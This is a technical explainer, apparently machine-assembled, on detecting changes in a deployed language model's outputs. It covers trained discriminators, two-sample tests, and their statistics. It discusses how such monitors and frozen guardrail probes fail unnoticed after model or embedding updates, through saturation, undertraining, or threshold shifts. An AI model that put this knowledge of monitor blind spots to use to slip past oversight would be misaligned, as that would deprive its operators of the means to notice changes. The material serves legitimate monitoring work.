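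Leaving the prompt out of the discriminator's input can hide a change. Suppose 30% of the prompts on the fixed list are coding requests, and an update raises the refusal rate by 7 percentage points on those and lowers it by 3 points on the rest. The overall refusal rate stays the same, because 0.3 × 7 equals 0.7 × 3, so a discriminator that is given only whether each reply is a refusal cannot detect the update. If it is also given the kind of request, the total variation distance between the samples from before and after the update is 0.042. With live traffic, however, including the prompt makes a change in the mix of requests easier to detect, and the operator wants the discriminator to ignore that change.

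A fixed list becomes less representative as people find new uses for the system. With a pinned copy, the operator can use paired prompts instead, sampling requests from current traffic and sending each to both versions. In the example, coding requests then make up 40% of both samples. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of requests and a fresh one. The persistent set makes results comparable across updates, and the fresh set covers new uses.

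When the old and new versions answer the same prompts, putting one reply to a prompt in the training set and the other in the held-out set can mask a real change. Suppose the old reply to a question about train timetables is in the training set and the new reply is held out. A discriminator that has memorised "train timetables" as a sign of the old version will label the held-out reply wrongly, and over many such pairs its accuracy can fall below one half. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to identify language models from their text, keeps all replies to one prompt on the same side of the split.

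Modarres and colleagues also found that accuracy depends heavily on the kind of prompt. They trained a classifier to identify which of eight models wrote a reply, then tested it on new prompts. It was correct for 95% of replies to requests for arguments or advice and 88% for creative tasks, but only 36% for requests to rewrite a text. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They explain that rewriting tasks determine much of the reply's content and structure, which leaves less room for models to differ. Open-ended prompts are therefore likely to reveal a change sooner, but an operator whose customers mainly want texts rewritten still needs to test that task, probably with a larger sample.

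If the operator has only logs of live traffic but knows each request's category, reweighting can restore the old mix. In the coding example, each current reply about code would count 0.75 times (0.3/0.4) and every other reply 1.17 times (0.7/0.6), which brings the share containing code back to 34%. This corrects only for changes in the mix of categories. If users had also moved from one programming language to another, the discriminator could still raise an alarm.

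Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) developed a more general test for this problem in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*. The operator specifies a context that may change, such as the time of day or the type of request, and the test checks whether examples with the same context still follow the same distribution. In their example, a batch of night-time photographs containing only wolves and owls should not raise an alarm, but owls in daytime photographs should.

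An ordinary permutation test shuffles the labels "reference" and "current" at random to estimate how large the statistic would be if nothing had changed. Cobb and Van Looveren instead train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that an example is current, and reassign the labels according to these probabilities. The reassigned samples preserve the change in context, so that change alone should not trigger an alarm. The contexts in the two samples must overlap, because the method cannot be used to test replies to a kind of request that never occurred in the reference period.

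### How easily classifiers tell language models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how distinctive each model's replies are by giving the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 replies from each. To identify which model wrote a reply, they fine-tuned LLM2vec, a language model adapted to produce embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text). They trained this classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the other 1,000. It named the correct model for 97.1% of the test replies, compared with 20% for guessing.

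To find out what gave the models away, they repeated the experiment with altered replies:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full reply | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| Summary written by another model | 58.1% |
| First token only | about 50% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is therefore enough to tell which model wrote most replies. For example, GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and used common words like "the" and "and" much less than the other models. A discriminator could raise an alarm just because a new version of a model no longer begins its replies with "Certainly".

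An operator who doesn't care about such habits can remove some of them from the text before training the discriminator. Modarres and colleagues cut words from the beginning and end of each reply, removed its formatting and punctuation, and converted it to lower case. Accuracy in distinguishing their eight models fell from 81% to 67%, but much of the difference between the models remained.

Models from five companies are much easier to tell apart than two versions of one model. When Sun and colleagues compared four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. Different ways of sampling from one Llama model were even harder to distinguish, with accuracy of at most 59.6% for any pair, against 50% for guessing. One of these methods, greedy decoding, always chooses the most probable token, so sending the same prompt ten times would usually reveal it because the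 replies would be identical. A classifier that receives one reply at a time cannot compare replies to the same prompt.

Paired prompts can make related models easier to separate. Modarres and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish Llama 3.1 from Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, using embeddings of their replies, and it reached 59.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 73.3% when they subtracted from each embedding the mean embedding of all the compared models' replies to the same prompt, which removes much of the prompt's effect. A monitor with a pinned copy can use the same technique. When only two replies contribute to the mean, the two results are exact opposites, so 1,000 prompts provide 1,000 independent observations rather than 2,000.

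### From pixels to features

In 2016, when image generators were far cruder than they are now, Lopez-Paz and Oquab showed how much a test's result can depend on the representation. They trained DCGANs (GANs built from convolutional networks) on photographs of bedrooms and faces, varying the size of the networks and training them for between 1 and 200 passes through the data. They then tried to rank the generators with two-sample tests, using 10,000 held-out examples for each.

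Every test run on raw pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generated ones contained checkerboard-like artefacts. Lopez-Paz and Oquab then ran the tests on features extracted from all the images by ResNet-34, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. Different generators now received different scores, so they could be ranked. Lopez-Paz and Oquab admit that this ranking is hard to evaluate objectively, but they thought it could help in choosing a model or deciding when to stop training.

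The features helped because they discarded information. If D is any discriminator that receives only the features φ(x) of an output x, then D(φ(x)) is also a discriminator on the original outputs. The best discriminator on the outputs is therefore at least as good as the best one on the features, so total variation, the JSD and every other f-divergence shrink or stay the same when features replace the outputs. The JSD stays the same only if all outputs with identical features have the same density ratio.

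This rule concerns the best possible discriminators. When training examples are limited, good features can still improve the discriminator an operator actually obtains. Sun and colleagues gave the same replies to several pretrained text models, and accuracy on the five chat models ranged from 90.5% with the weakest to 97.1% with LLM2vec. The gain from subtracting the prompt's mean embedding is also consistent with the rule, because the mean contains information from another system's reply.

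The monitor cannot detect changes in anything the features discard. The same limit applies to a behaviour score, which measures only one property of each output, such as toxicity. An operator can instead train two discriminators, one on complete replies and one on features that ignore formatting and common phrases. If only the first can tell the samples apart, the change is probably stylistic, although the features may also have discarded something important.

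### When the embedding model changes

Embeddings introduce a second model that may change. If an operator embeds the reference replies with one version of an embedding model and the current replies with the next, a discriminator could separate the samples almost perfectly even if the replies were identical. Two versions can be incompatible even when their embeddings have the same number of dimensions. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on one release of Tessera, an embedding model for satellite data, failed substantially on embeddings of the same size from another release. A converter fitted to a few thousand pairs of embeddings for the same locations recovered much of the lost performance.

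Retraining, the more obvious remedy, can be slow when many systems depend on the same embeddings. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes migrations to new embeddings that often took months or even quarters. Organisations therefore have a reason to keep using old classifiers.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of a Qwen language model, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifier's AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching confidence alone could easily have missed the failure.

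The experiment is weak evidence about real updates. Sahoo and colleagues' formula adds noise of size 0.02 to each dimension of an embedding of length 1. With 896 dimensions, the noise has a total length of about 0.60 (0.02 × √896), which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree they describe. They also acknowledge that real updates may alter embeddings in other ways.

Experiments with actual model changes give more varied results. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Quantization left most of their performance intact, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examined 18 cases from 16 updates to public language models. Each probe separated harmful prompts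 from harmless ones, using a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts before the update. The AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in every case, and no case met Duan's criteria for an unreliable probe.

Yet the share of harmless prompts above the threshold at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one other case it fell by more than half. An update can raise or lower all the scores together. This barely changes their ranking, and therefore the AUC, but it moves many scores across a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim could correct this without new labels by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and resetting the threshold.

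The operator of a discriminator monitor can avoid most of these problems by storing the original outputs as well as their embeddings. When the embedding model changes, the operator can embed both samples again with the new version and retrain the discriminator. Results from before and after the change will still not be directly comparable, because the new embeddings may preserve different information. The operator can measure this effect by repeating an earlier comparison with the new embeddings.

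## Training the discriminator and checking that it has converged

A divergence estimate near zero may mean that the system has not changed, or only that the discriminator's training stopped too early or went wrong. The operator of a GAN might hope to avoid this problem by reusing the discriminator from the GAN's own training.

### Discriminators left over from GAN training

If GAN training succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs one half for every image, which makes it useless as a monitor. If the generator later changes, the discriminator may keep giving scores near one half, because nothing in its training determined how it should score the new images.

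Most GAN training stops before convergence. The discriminator then reflects the generator's latest outputs, because each training step adjusts it to the current batch. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces the Dirac-GAN, an example small enough to show exactly what such a discriminator has learned at any moment.

In the Dirac-GAN, every real data point is the number 0, and the generator always outputs the same number, θ. The discriminator multiplies its input x by its only parameter, ψ, and converts the product into a probability that x came from the generator. Real data always get a probability of one half, because ψ × 0 is 0, while the generator's output gets 1/(1 + e^(−ψθ)). The training objective is

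L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), where f(t) = −ln(1 + e^(−t)).

The discriminator's updates raise L and the generator's updates lower it. If both take infinitely small steps, the parameters change at the rates

dθ/dt = −ψ f′(ψθ) and dψ/dt = θ f′(ψθ).

The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is 2θ(dθ/dt) + 2ψ(dψ/dt), and these two terms cancel. The sum θ² + ψ² therefore stays constant, so the two parameters move around a circle and never reach the equilibrium at θ = ψ = 0. Half a turn around a circle of radius 1 looks like this:

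| Generator's output θ | Discriminator's slope ψ | Probability of "generated" for the generator's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first and last rows, the generator is as far from the data as it ever gets, yet the discriminator gives its output the same probability as real data. In the fourth row, the discriminator rates the generator's output as more likely to be real than the data. A new discriminator trained with θ held at 1 would tell the two apart. Its slope would keep growing, and the probability for the generator's output would approach 1.

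Mescheder and colleagues proved that the parameters in this example spiral outwards at any learning rate if both networks update at the same time, and they observed stable cycles when the networks took turns. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that the parameters also circle under a relativistic loss, which scores real and generated examples relative to each other. Adding noise to the inputs or penalising steep slopes makes training converge in this example, but to a discriminator that outputs one half for every input.

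The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case because all its data lie at a single point. Mescheder and colleagues cite a proof that GAN training converges if it starts near the equilibrium and the data and generator distributions both spread over the whole space of possible outputs. They doubt that natural images meet this condition.

Evidence from real GANs also suggests that their discriminators miss much of the difference between real and generated images. In *Investigating Shifts in GAN Output-Distributions*, Durall and Keuper (2021) reduced both kinds of image to colour histograms, which record how often each shade occurs but not where. For each of seven datasets, they trained two simple classifiers on 8,000 histograms and tested them on 2,000 others. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 85%, and an accuracy of 85% implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.70. Durall and Keuper ask why GAN discriminators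 seem unable to detect such evident differences. The Dirac-GAN suggests that the discriminator may lag behind a moving generator. However, Durall and Keuper did not report how the GANs' own discriminators scored the same images, so the size of the gap between those discriminators and the simple classifiers is unknown.

### Frozen and retrained discriminators

An operator who trains a new discriminator still has to choose whether to freeze it and score every later sample by the one difference it learned, or to retrain it from scratch with each current sample.

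Freezing the discriminator lets the operator test on every current output, since none is needed for training, and score each output as it arrives. Scores from March and June are comparable because they come from the same function. But a frozen discriminator responds only to differences like those it learned. Suppose it learned that the support assistant's refusals had become more common. The operator then repairs the assistant, and its shares of answers, questions and refusals return to their approved levels, but half of its answers now quote the wrong refund period. If the frozen discriminator scores replies only by type, its average score is the same as it was at approval. The total variation distance between the approved and current outputs is now at least 0.25, however, so a retrained discriminator could reach an accuracy of 62.5%.

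*DriftGAN*, by Fellicious, Julka and colleagues (2024), uses a GAN's own discriminator to monitor the data entering a prediction model, rather than a generator's outputs. Its generator predicts the next data point in a stream from the preceding ones. The discriminator assigns each point to the current distribution, to one of the recorded past distributions, or to a class for unfamiliar data. The generator's imperfect predictions serve as training examples for this last class. The system signals drift if the discriminator assigns every point in a batch to the same class and that class is not the current distribution. If the distribution is new, the system adds a class for it and retrains.

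Fellicious and colleagues report better results than existing methods on most of their datasets. But they measured the accuracy of a second classifier that relied on the drift signals, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate the signals were. The unanimity rule suits abrupt and complete changes much better than partial ones. If 16% of a model's replies came from faulty servers, and the discriminator identified every faulty reply, it would flag all ten replies in a batch only about once in 90 million batches.

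A language model trained to predict the next token has no leftover discriminator, but detectors of AI-written text are frozen discriminators of a similar kind. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on one collection of texts at a time and tested it on others:

| Training collection | Test collection | AUC | AI texts detected when 1% of human texts are flagged |
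|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | IntelLabs | 1.000 | 99.9% |
| IntelLabs | MAGE (ten mixed domains) | 0.533 | 3.4% |
| MIRAGE (five mixed domains) | MIRAGE | 0.976 | 78.4% |
| MIRAGE | IntelLabs | 0.995 | 89.1% |
| MIRAGE | FAID (academic writing) | 0.920 | 4.2% |

The results on unfamiliar text range from excellent to almost random, and a detector can fail in ways the AUC doesn't show. The detector trained on MIRAGE ranked most FAID texts correctly, but at a strict threshold it caught hardly any AI writing.

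Shen and colleagues then changed only the subject matter. They trained on nine of MAGE's ten domains, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each domain. The detectors gave 60.4% of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being AI-written. A frozen monitor could fail in the same way when customers begin to ask about something new, confidently assigning ordinary replies to the changed system when only the requests had changed.

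Retraining avoids this mismatch because the held-out outputs come from the same two samples as the training outputs. Shen and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adapting each detector to the new domain with ten labelled examples of each class. This raised the average share of AI texts detected at the strict threshold from 58.8% to 62.5%, and combining the adapted detector with the original raised it to 69.0%. Labelled examples are scarce for a text detector, but a monitor's operator knows the source of every output and can retrain on thousands.

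A retrained discriminator is the better choice for detecting unknown changes, although it requires more computation and uses part of each sample for training. A frozen discriminator can still detect a known fault, such as a routing error that has happened before, with little computation.

### Discriminators used in the training loss

Some language models have a discriminator left over from training. Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, while keeping it close to a reference model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced a version called GANPO in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*. It uses two discriminators, one for preferred replies and one for rejected replies. Both receive hidden states, the lists of numbers a language model computes in its final layer, and learn to tell those of the model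 being trained from those of the reference model. The loss for the model being trained includes a penalty that shrinks as the discriminators become less able to tell the two apart.

If these discriminators were used to monitor drift, a low reading would be weak evidence that the new model has stayed close to the reference model, because training lowered that reading directly. The new model may have become more like the reference model, or it may have changed in ways that these discriminators cannot detect. Each discriminator also takes only one step for every step of the model, so it can lag behind the model, as in the Dirac-GAN.

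A second difficulty is that GANPO's discriminators compare how the two models represent replies from a fixed dataset, while a monitor has to compare the replies the models write themselves. Jiang and colleagues propose GANPO as a training method and do not claim that it can monitor a model. An operator who wants an independent measurement can wait until the weights are final, collect outputs from both models, and train a new discriminator on those outputs, preferably with a different architecture.

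### Undertraining and overfitting

Training can stop too early even when both samples are fixed. The training time needed depends on the shift, and large shifts can be misleadingly quick to learn. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images were remarkably good.

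The loss of the support assistant's discriminator can fall only from 0.693 to 0.685, and random variation between batches can easily hide a drop that small. An operator who stops after 50 steps because the loss looks flat may wrongly conclude that the assistant's outputs have not changed. Averaging the loss over many batches makes a slow decline easier to see.

If training goes on too long, the discriminator overfits, and its loss on outputs outside the training set rises, often above ln 2. Choosing when to stop requires a third set of outputs, which the operator can get by setting aside a smaller part of the training half for validation. The operator then trains on the rest and keeps the version of the discriminator with the lowest validation loss. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that any such selection is allowed if it uses only the training half.

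They also note that a flexible classifier can learn subtle differences that a simple one might miss, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer outputs for the test. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer of 20 units was enough, and more flexible classifiers brought no significant improvement. Those experiments used mostly simple data, however, and long replies from a language model may well need a larger network or pretrained features.

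### Saturation

A discriminator can also separate the two sets of outputs too easily, as in the comparison of the support assistant with human agents. More training does not help, because the reading is already at its maximum.

Arjovsky and Bottou explained why this happens so often with generated images. The support of a distribution is roughly the set of outputs it can produce. If two distributions have bounded supports with a gap between them, however narrow, some smooth discriminator can tell them apart without error. The JSD is then ln 2, its maximum, whether the images differ greatly or too little for a person to notice.

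A perfect discriminator can exist even when the supports intersect. A generator might turn 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image, which consists of 12,288 numbers. Its images then occupy a set of at most 100 dimensions within a 12,288-dimensional space, much as a curve is a one-dimensional set on a two-dimensional sheet of paper. Two curves drawn at random may cross, but usually only at isolated points, which have zero probability under a distribution spread along either curve. Arjovsky and Bottou proved the same for higher dimensions. A perfect discriminator exists and the JSD is ln 2 unless two such sets align perfectly over some region, which almost any small disturbance prevents.

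This theorem does not apply directly to text. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so the old and new versions have the same support. But the two versions can still put almost all of their probability on different sequences, and the discriminator then correctly identifies which version produced nearly every reply in a sample of realistic size.

The density ratio becomes hard to estimate long before the supports of the two distributions separate. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They found that when the Kullback-Leibler divergence exceeds about 20 nats, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while its estimate of the ratio is poor. Long texts can reach that level through small changes, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.1 nats per token gives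 25 nats for a 250-token reply.

Rhodes and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two one-dimensional Gaussian distributions, one with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ and the other with a standard deviation of 1. They gave the classifier the correct formula for the density ratio, with one unknown parameter, and searched a grid for the value with the lowest loss. This ruled out a weak model or failed optimization as the cause of any error. Yet the value with the lowest loss on 10,000 samples was far from the true one.

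The cause is a lack of samples just outside the narrow distribution. Almost all of that distribution's samples lie within 0.000004 of the centre, while the nearest of 10,000 samples from the broad one typically lies about 0.0001 away. A classifier can put its boundary anywhere between these distances and still label every sample correctly, so the data barely determine how the ratio changes there. The KL divergence of the broad distribution from the narrow one is only about 13.3 nats here, which suggests that 20 nats is a rule of thumb rather than a safe limit.

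In this experiment, more data reduced the error slowly, by roughly equal amounts each time the sample size was multiplied by a constant factor. Rhodes and colleagues therefore build a chain of intermediate samples between the two distributions, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios. With 100 samples, this method gave a better estimate than a single classifier did with 100,000.

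*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) identifies a weakness in this remedy. Each classifier in the chain is trained on two neighbouring samples, but the final calculation applies it to outputs from the ends of the chain, which may be unlike anything in its training data. In the paper's example, with narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and 1 and three intermediate distributions, each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own data, but the product of their density-ratio estimates was wrong. The paper instead trains one classifier to separate the two original samples and some auxiliary samples that overlap both. An operator could try either method with stored samples from the intervening months, but if the change was sudden, no month would have intermediate outputs.

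*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) also proves a limit on measuring the KL divergence of q from p. If a procedure gives a reliable lower bound on this divergence whatever p and q are, the bound it computes from N samples of q will almost never exceed ln N, even if the procedure has complete knowledge of p.

Their proof compares q with a mixture that draws each output from p with probability 1/N and otherwise from q. The mixture gives every output at least 1/N times its probability under p, so the density ratio of p to the mixture never exceeds N, and the KL divergence is at most ln N. But a sample of N outputs from the mixture has a probability of at least 0.25 (about 0.37 for large N) of containing nothing from p, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from q. If the procedure often reported more than ln N for q, it would also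 do so too often for the mixture, for which the report would be false.

With 1,000 outputs, the largest lower bound an operator could normally guarantee is therefore 6.9 nats. Guaranteeing a lower bound of 20 nats would take about 485 million outputs. McAllester and Stratos also show that an earlier paper misapplied a standard inequality when it claimed that a neural network could measure large values with a moderate number of samples.

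An alarm is still possible under this limit, because a divergence of 6.9 nats is already enormous. The limit does not apply in the same way to the total variation distance, which a mixture of this kind changes by at most 1/N. The limit matters when someone reports that a system's divergence has grown from 30 nats to 60, because samples of ordinary size cannot support that claim without assumptions about the distributions.

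### Checking the curves, seeds and calibration

The training and validation losses, plotted over time, reveal most failures. The third column of this table refers to a planted shift, a change of known size that the operator makes to a stored sample:

| Training loss | Validation loss | Result with a planted shift | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near ln 2 | Near ln 2 | Not detected | Undertraining, a weak network or too little data |
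| Near ln 2 | Near ln 2 | Detected | No shift as large and as easy to learn as the planted one |
| Far below ln 2 | Above ln 2 | Depends on when training stops | Overfitting |
| Near zero | Near zero | Reading does not change | Saturation |

The first two rows have identical curves, which is why the curves alone cannot establish that nothing has changed.

Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much the result depends on the initial weights and the order of the examples. If five runs on the same data give lower bounds of 0.007, 0.007, 0.006, 0.001 and 0.000 nats, at least two probably failed to learn something that the others found. An operator who had only one of those two runs would have missed the shift.

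Reporting the best of several held-out results inflates the false-alarm rate. With ten independent tests at a false-alarm rate of 5% each, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The operator can instead choose a run by its validation loss, or average the scores from all runs and test the result once. Averaging has the advantage that the cross-entropy of the averaged scores is never higher than the runs' average cross-entropy.

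A discriminator is calibrated if, among validation replies with a given score, the share that are reference replies matches that score. Shen and colleagues' detectors were badly calibrated on unfamiliar domains. They gave 99.4% of texts a score below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 69% of these confident predictions were correct. Each confident error adds at least 3.0 to the total loss, so the average loss must be at least 0.92. A lower bound on the JSD calculated from that loss would be negative, although the detectors labelled more than two thirds of the texts correctly.

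A simple correction is to convert the scores to logits, log(s/(1 − s)) for a score s, multiply them all by the constant that gives the lowest validation loss, and convert them back. For the overconfident discriminator that scored the support assistant's answers 0.7, questions 0.5 and refusals 0.3, the best constant is about 0.34. The scores become 0.57, 0.50 and 0.43, and the lower bound rises from −0.019 to 0.0072 nats, close to the true 0.0078. This correction doesn't change how the outputs are ranked, so it can't fix a discriminator that has learned nothing.

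### Planting shifts of known size

The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on a problem with a known answer. Lopez-Paz and Oquab first ran their tests on pairs of samples from the same Gaussian distribution, with between 25 and 10,000 examples and 100 repetitions at each size. The false alarm rate stayed within the 5% they had allowed, apart from random variation. They then compared a Gaussian with a Student's t-distribution of the same mean and variance. The t-distribution approaches the Gaussian as its degrees of freedom increase, so they could reduce the difference step by step and see when the tests began to miss it.

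An operator can do the same with stored outputs. Suppose the support assistant's operator has kept 10,000 reference replies, consisting of 5,000 answers, 3,000 questions and 2,000 refusals. The operator can divide 8,000 of them into two samples that have no reply in common:

| | Answers | Questions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged sample | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Planted sample | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

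The second sample contains each kind of reply in the same proportion as the assistant's output after refusals rose by half. If replies of each kind are alike across the two samples, a well-trained discriminator should reach an average accuracy of about 55% and a lower bound close to 0.0078 nats. Duplicating refusals to increase their number would spoil the check, because copies of the same reply could end up in both the training and held-out sets.

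Inserting a phrase that never occurs in the reference sample is even simpler. If the operator adds it to a random share of the replies in one sample, the ideal results are:

| Share of replies with the phrase | Total variation distance | Best accuracy | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 51% | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 55% | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 75% | 0.216 |

If the discriminator gives a lower bound of 0.034 nats for the second row, it has learned nearly all it can about the change. If it gives 0.005, the operator should train it for longer, add data or try another network before trusting a low reading on real outputs. A single trial is not enough, because the result depends on how the replies are randomly divided. Averaging several trials with different divisions gives a steadier result.

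Planting a known shift can also test for saturation. If the operator plants one in the current sample and the discriminator's reading against human writing stays at its maximum, that comparison cannot show whether the system is drifting further. Rhodes and colleagues' experiments show that a known answer is useful, because near-perfect accuracy did not reveal that the density ratios were wrong.

A successful check applies only to changes about as easy to learn as the planted one. A fixed phrase is much easier to learn than a subtle decline in the quality of legal advice, so the operator should plant several kinds of change, including some that require understanding the reply. Mixing in replies from a slightly older version of the model at a known rate is more realistic than inserting a phrase, but the mixing rate gives only an upper bound on the total variation distance. The position of the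 change also matters. A discriminator that reads only the first 512 tokens of each text, as Shen and colleagues' detectors do, would miss any change confined to the end of a long reply, however long it trained.

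## Setting the threshold and the sample size for one comparison

A planted shift shows whether the discriminator can learn a change. For a real comparison, the operator also needs a threshold, because held-out accuracy varies by chance even when the system has not changed. The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, and the number of held-out outputs then determines how small a change the test can detect.

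### The test step by step

In the classifier two-sample test of Lopez-Paz and Oquab, the operator labels two samples of equal size, pools and shuffles them, and splits the pool into a training set and a held-out set. The trained discriminator assigns each held-out output to one of the two samples by whether its score is above or below one half. The operator then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting at least the observed held-out accuracy if the two distributions were equal, and compares it with the chosen false-alarm rate.

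The p-value depends on how the discriminator's accuracy varies when the output distribution has not changed. In that case an output carries no information about its label, so the discriminator labels each held-out output correctly with probability 1/2. The number of correct labels among n held-out outputs then follows a Binomial(n, 1/2) distribution, and for large n the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/(2√n).

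This result holds for any discriminator. A badly trained one reduces the test's power but does not increase its false alarm rate.

An accuracy of 53% is therefore stronger evidence of a shift when it comes from more held-out outputs. With 200 outputs, it means 106 correct labels, and guessing would do at least as well 22% of the time. With 2,000, it means 1,060 correct labels, and guessing would do at least as well only 0.4% of the time.

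### Power and sample size

Suppose the trained discriminator's true accuracy is ½ + ε. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the false-alarm rate, so z is 2.33 for a rate of 0.01. The test raises an alarm when the held-out accuracy exceeds ½ + z/(2√n). That accuracy now has mean ½ + ε and standard deviation √(¼ − ε²)/√n, so the probability of an alarm is approximately

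power = Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula. Solving it for n gives the number of held-out outputs, counted over both samples, that a test needs. For a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a power of 0.9, the results are:

| True accuracy of the discriminator | ε | Held-out outputs needed | Accuracy that raises an alarm |
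|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | about 320 | 56.5% |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 1,300 | 53.2% |
| 52% | 0.02 | about 8,100 | 51.3% |
| 51% | 0.01 | about 32,500 | 50.6% |

The second row is the best case for the support assistant whose refusals rose by half. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed. If the discriminator is optimal, ε is half the total variation distance, and the number needed is about 13 divided by the square of that distance. Less strict requirements, such as a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, reduce the number considerably, to about 620 held-out replies for the support assistant.

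These numbers exclude training data. If the operator trains the discriminator on as many outputs as the test uses, the total rises to about 2,600 replies for the support assistant and to more than 16,000 outputs for a discriminator with 52% accuracy.

The ε in the formula describes the discriminator that training produces. If a discriminator could reach 55% accuracy but training stops at 53%, the test needs about 3,600 held-out outputs instead of 1,300. Deliberately introducing the smallest change worth detecting and training a discriminator on it gives a realistic value of ε.

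### Dividing the outputs between training and testing

When the total number of outputs is fixed, a larger training set usually raises ε but leaves fewer outputs for the test. Suppose an operator has 4,000 outputs and the discriminator's accuracy rises with the size of the training set as follows:

| Training outputs | Held-out outputs | True accuracy | Power at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
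| 1,000 | 3,000 | 53% | 83% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 54% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 54.5% | 70% |

Training on more of the samples tends to make the discriminator more accurate but leaves fewer for the test, so the most accurate discriminator can give the least powerful test. A common choice is to split the samples evenly between training and testing. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, adopted an even split as a sensible default before seeing any results, and Chen and Lei report that it works well in practice. An operator with plenty of stored reference outputs can try several splits on planted shifts, but has to fix the split before the real comparison to keep the false-alarm rate at its chosen value.

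### Accuracy, AUC, loss and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Accuracy has an exact null distribution, but Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that right-or-wrong results can have high variance and that their argument extends to losses with a continuous range of values. The AUC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance also use more of the information in the scores than accuracy does. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the fractions of the two samples that score below the cut-off.

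Suppose the support assistant's best discriminator scores 1,000 held-out replies from each sample, and the shares of answers, questions and refusals match the true ones exactly. The approximate p-values are:

| Statistic | Reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| AUC | 0.565 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mean loss, compared with ln 2 | 0.685 | 0.0025 |
| Mean loss, compared with its value for shuffled labels | 0.685 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
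| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.10 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |

All five would raise an alarm at a false-alarm rate of 0.01, but some would not with fewer replies. To reach a power of 0.9, the AUC needs about 900 held-out replies, while accuracy needs 1,300. The AUC also has the advantage of depending only on the order of the scores. If a discriminator scores every output above one half, its accuracy is exactly 50% on samples of equal size, even if it ranks the outputs well.

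The two rows for the mean loss differ because, if nothing had changed, this discriminator's expected loss would be 0.701 rather than ln 2, or 0.693. Its scores of 0.56 and 0.4 would then be slightly wrong. Comparing the observed loss of 0.685 with ln 2 therefore misses about half of the difference. The operator needs that comparison for a lower bound on the divergence, but for a test it is better to compare the observed loss with the losses obtained by shuffling the labels of the held-out replies many times.

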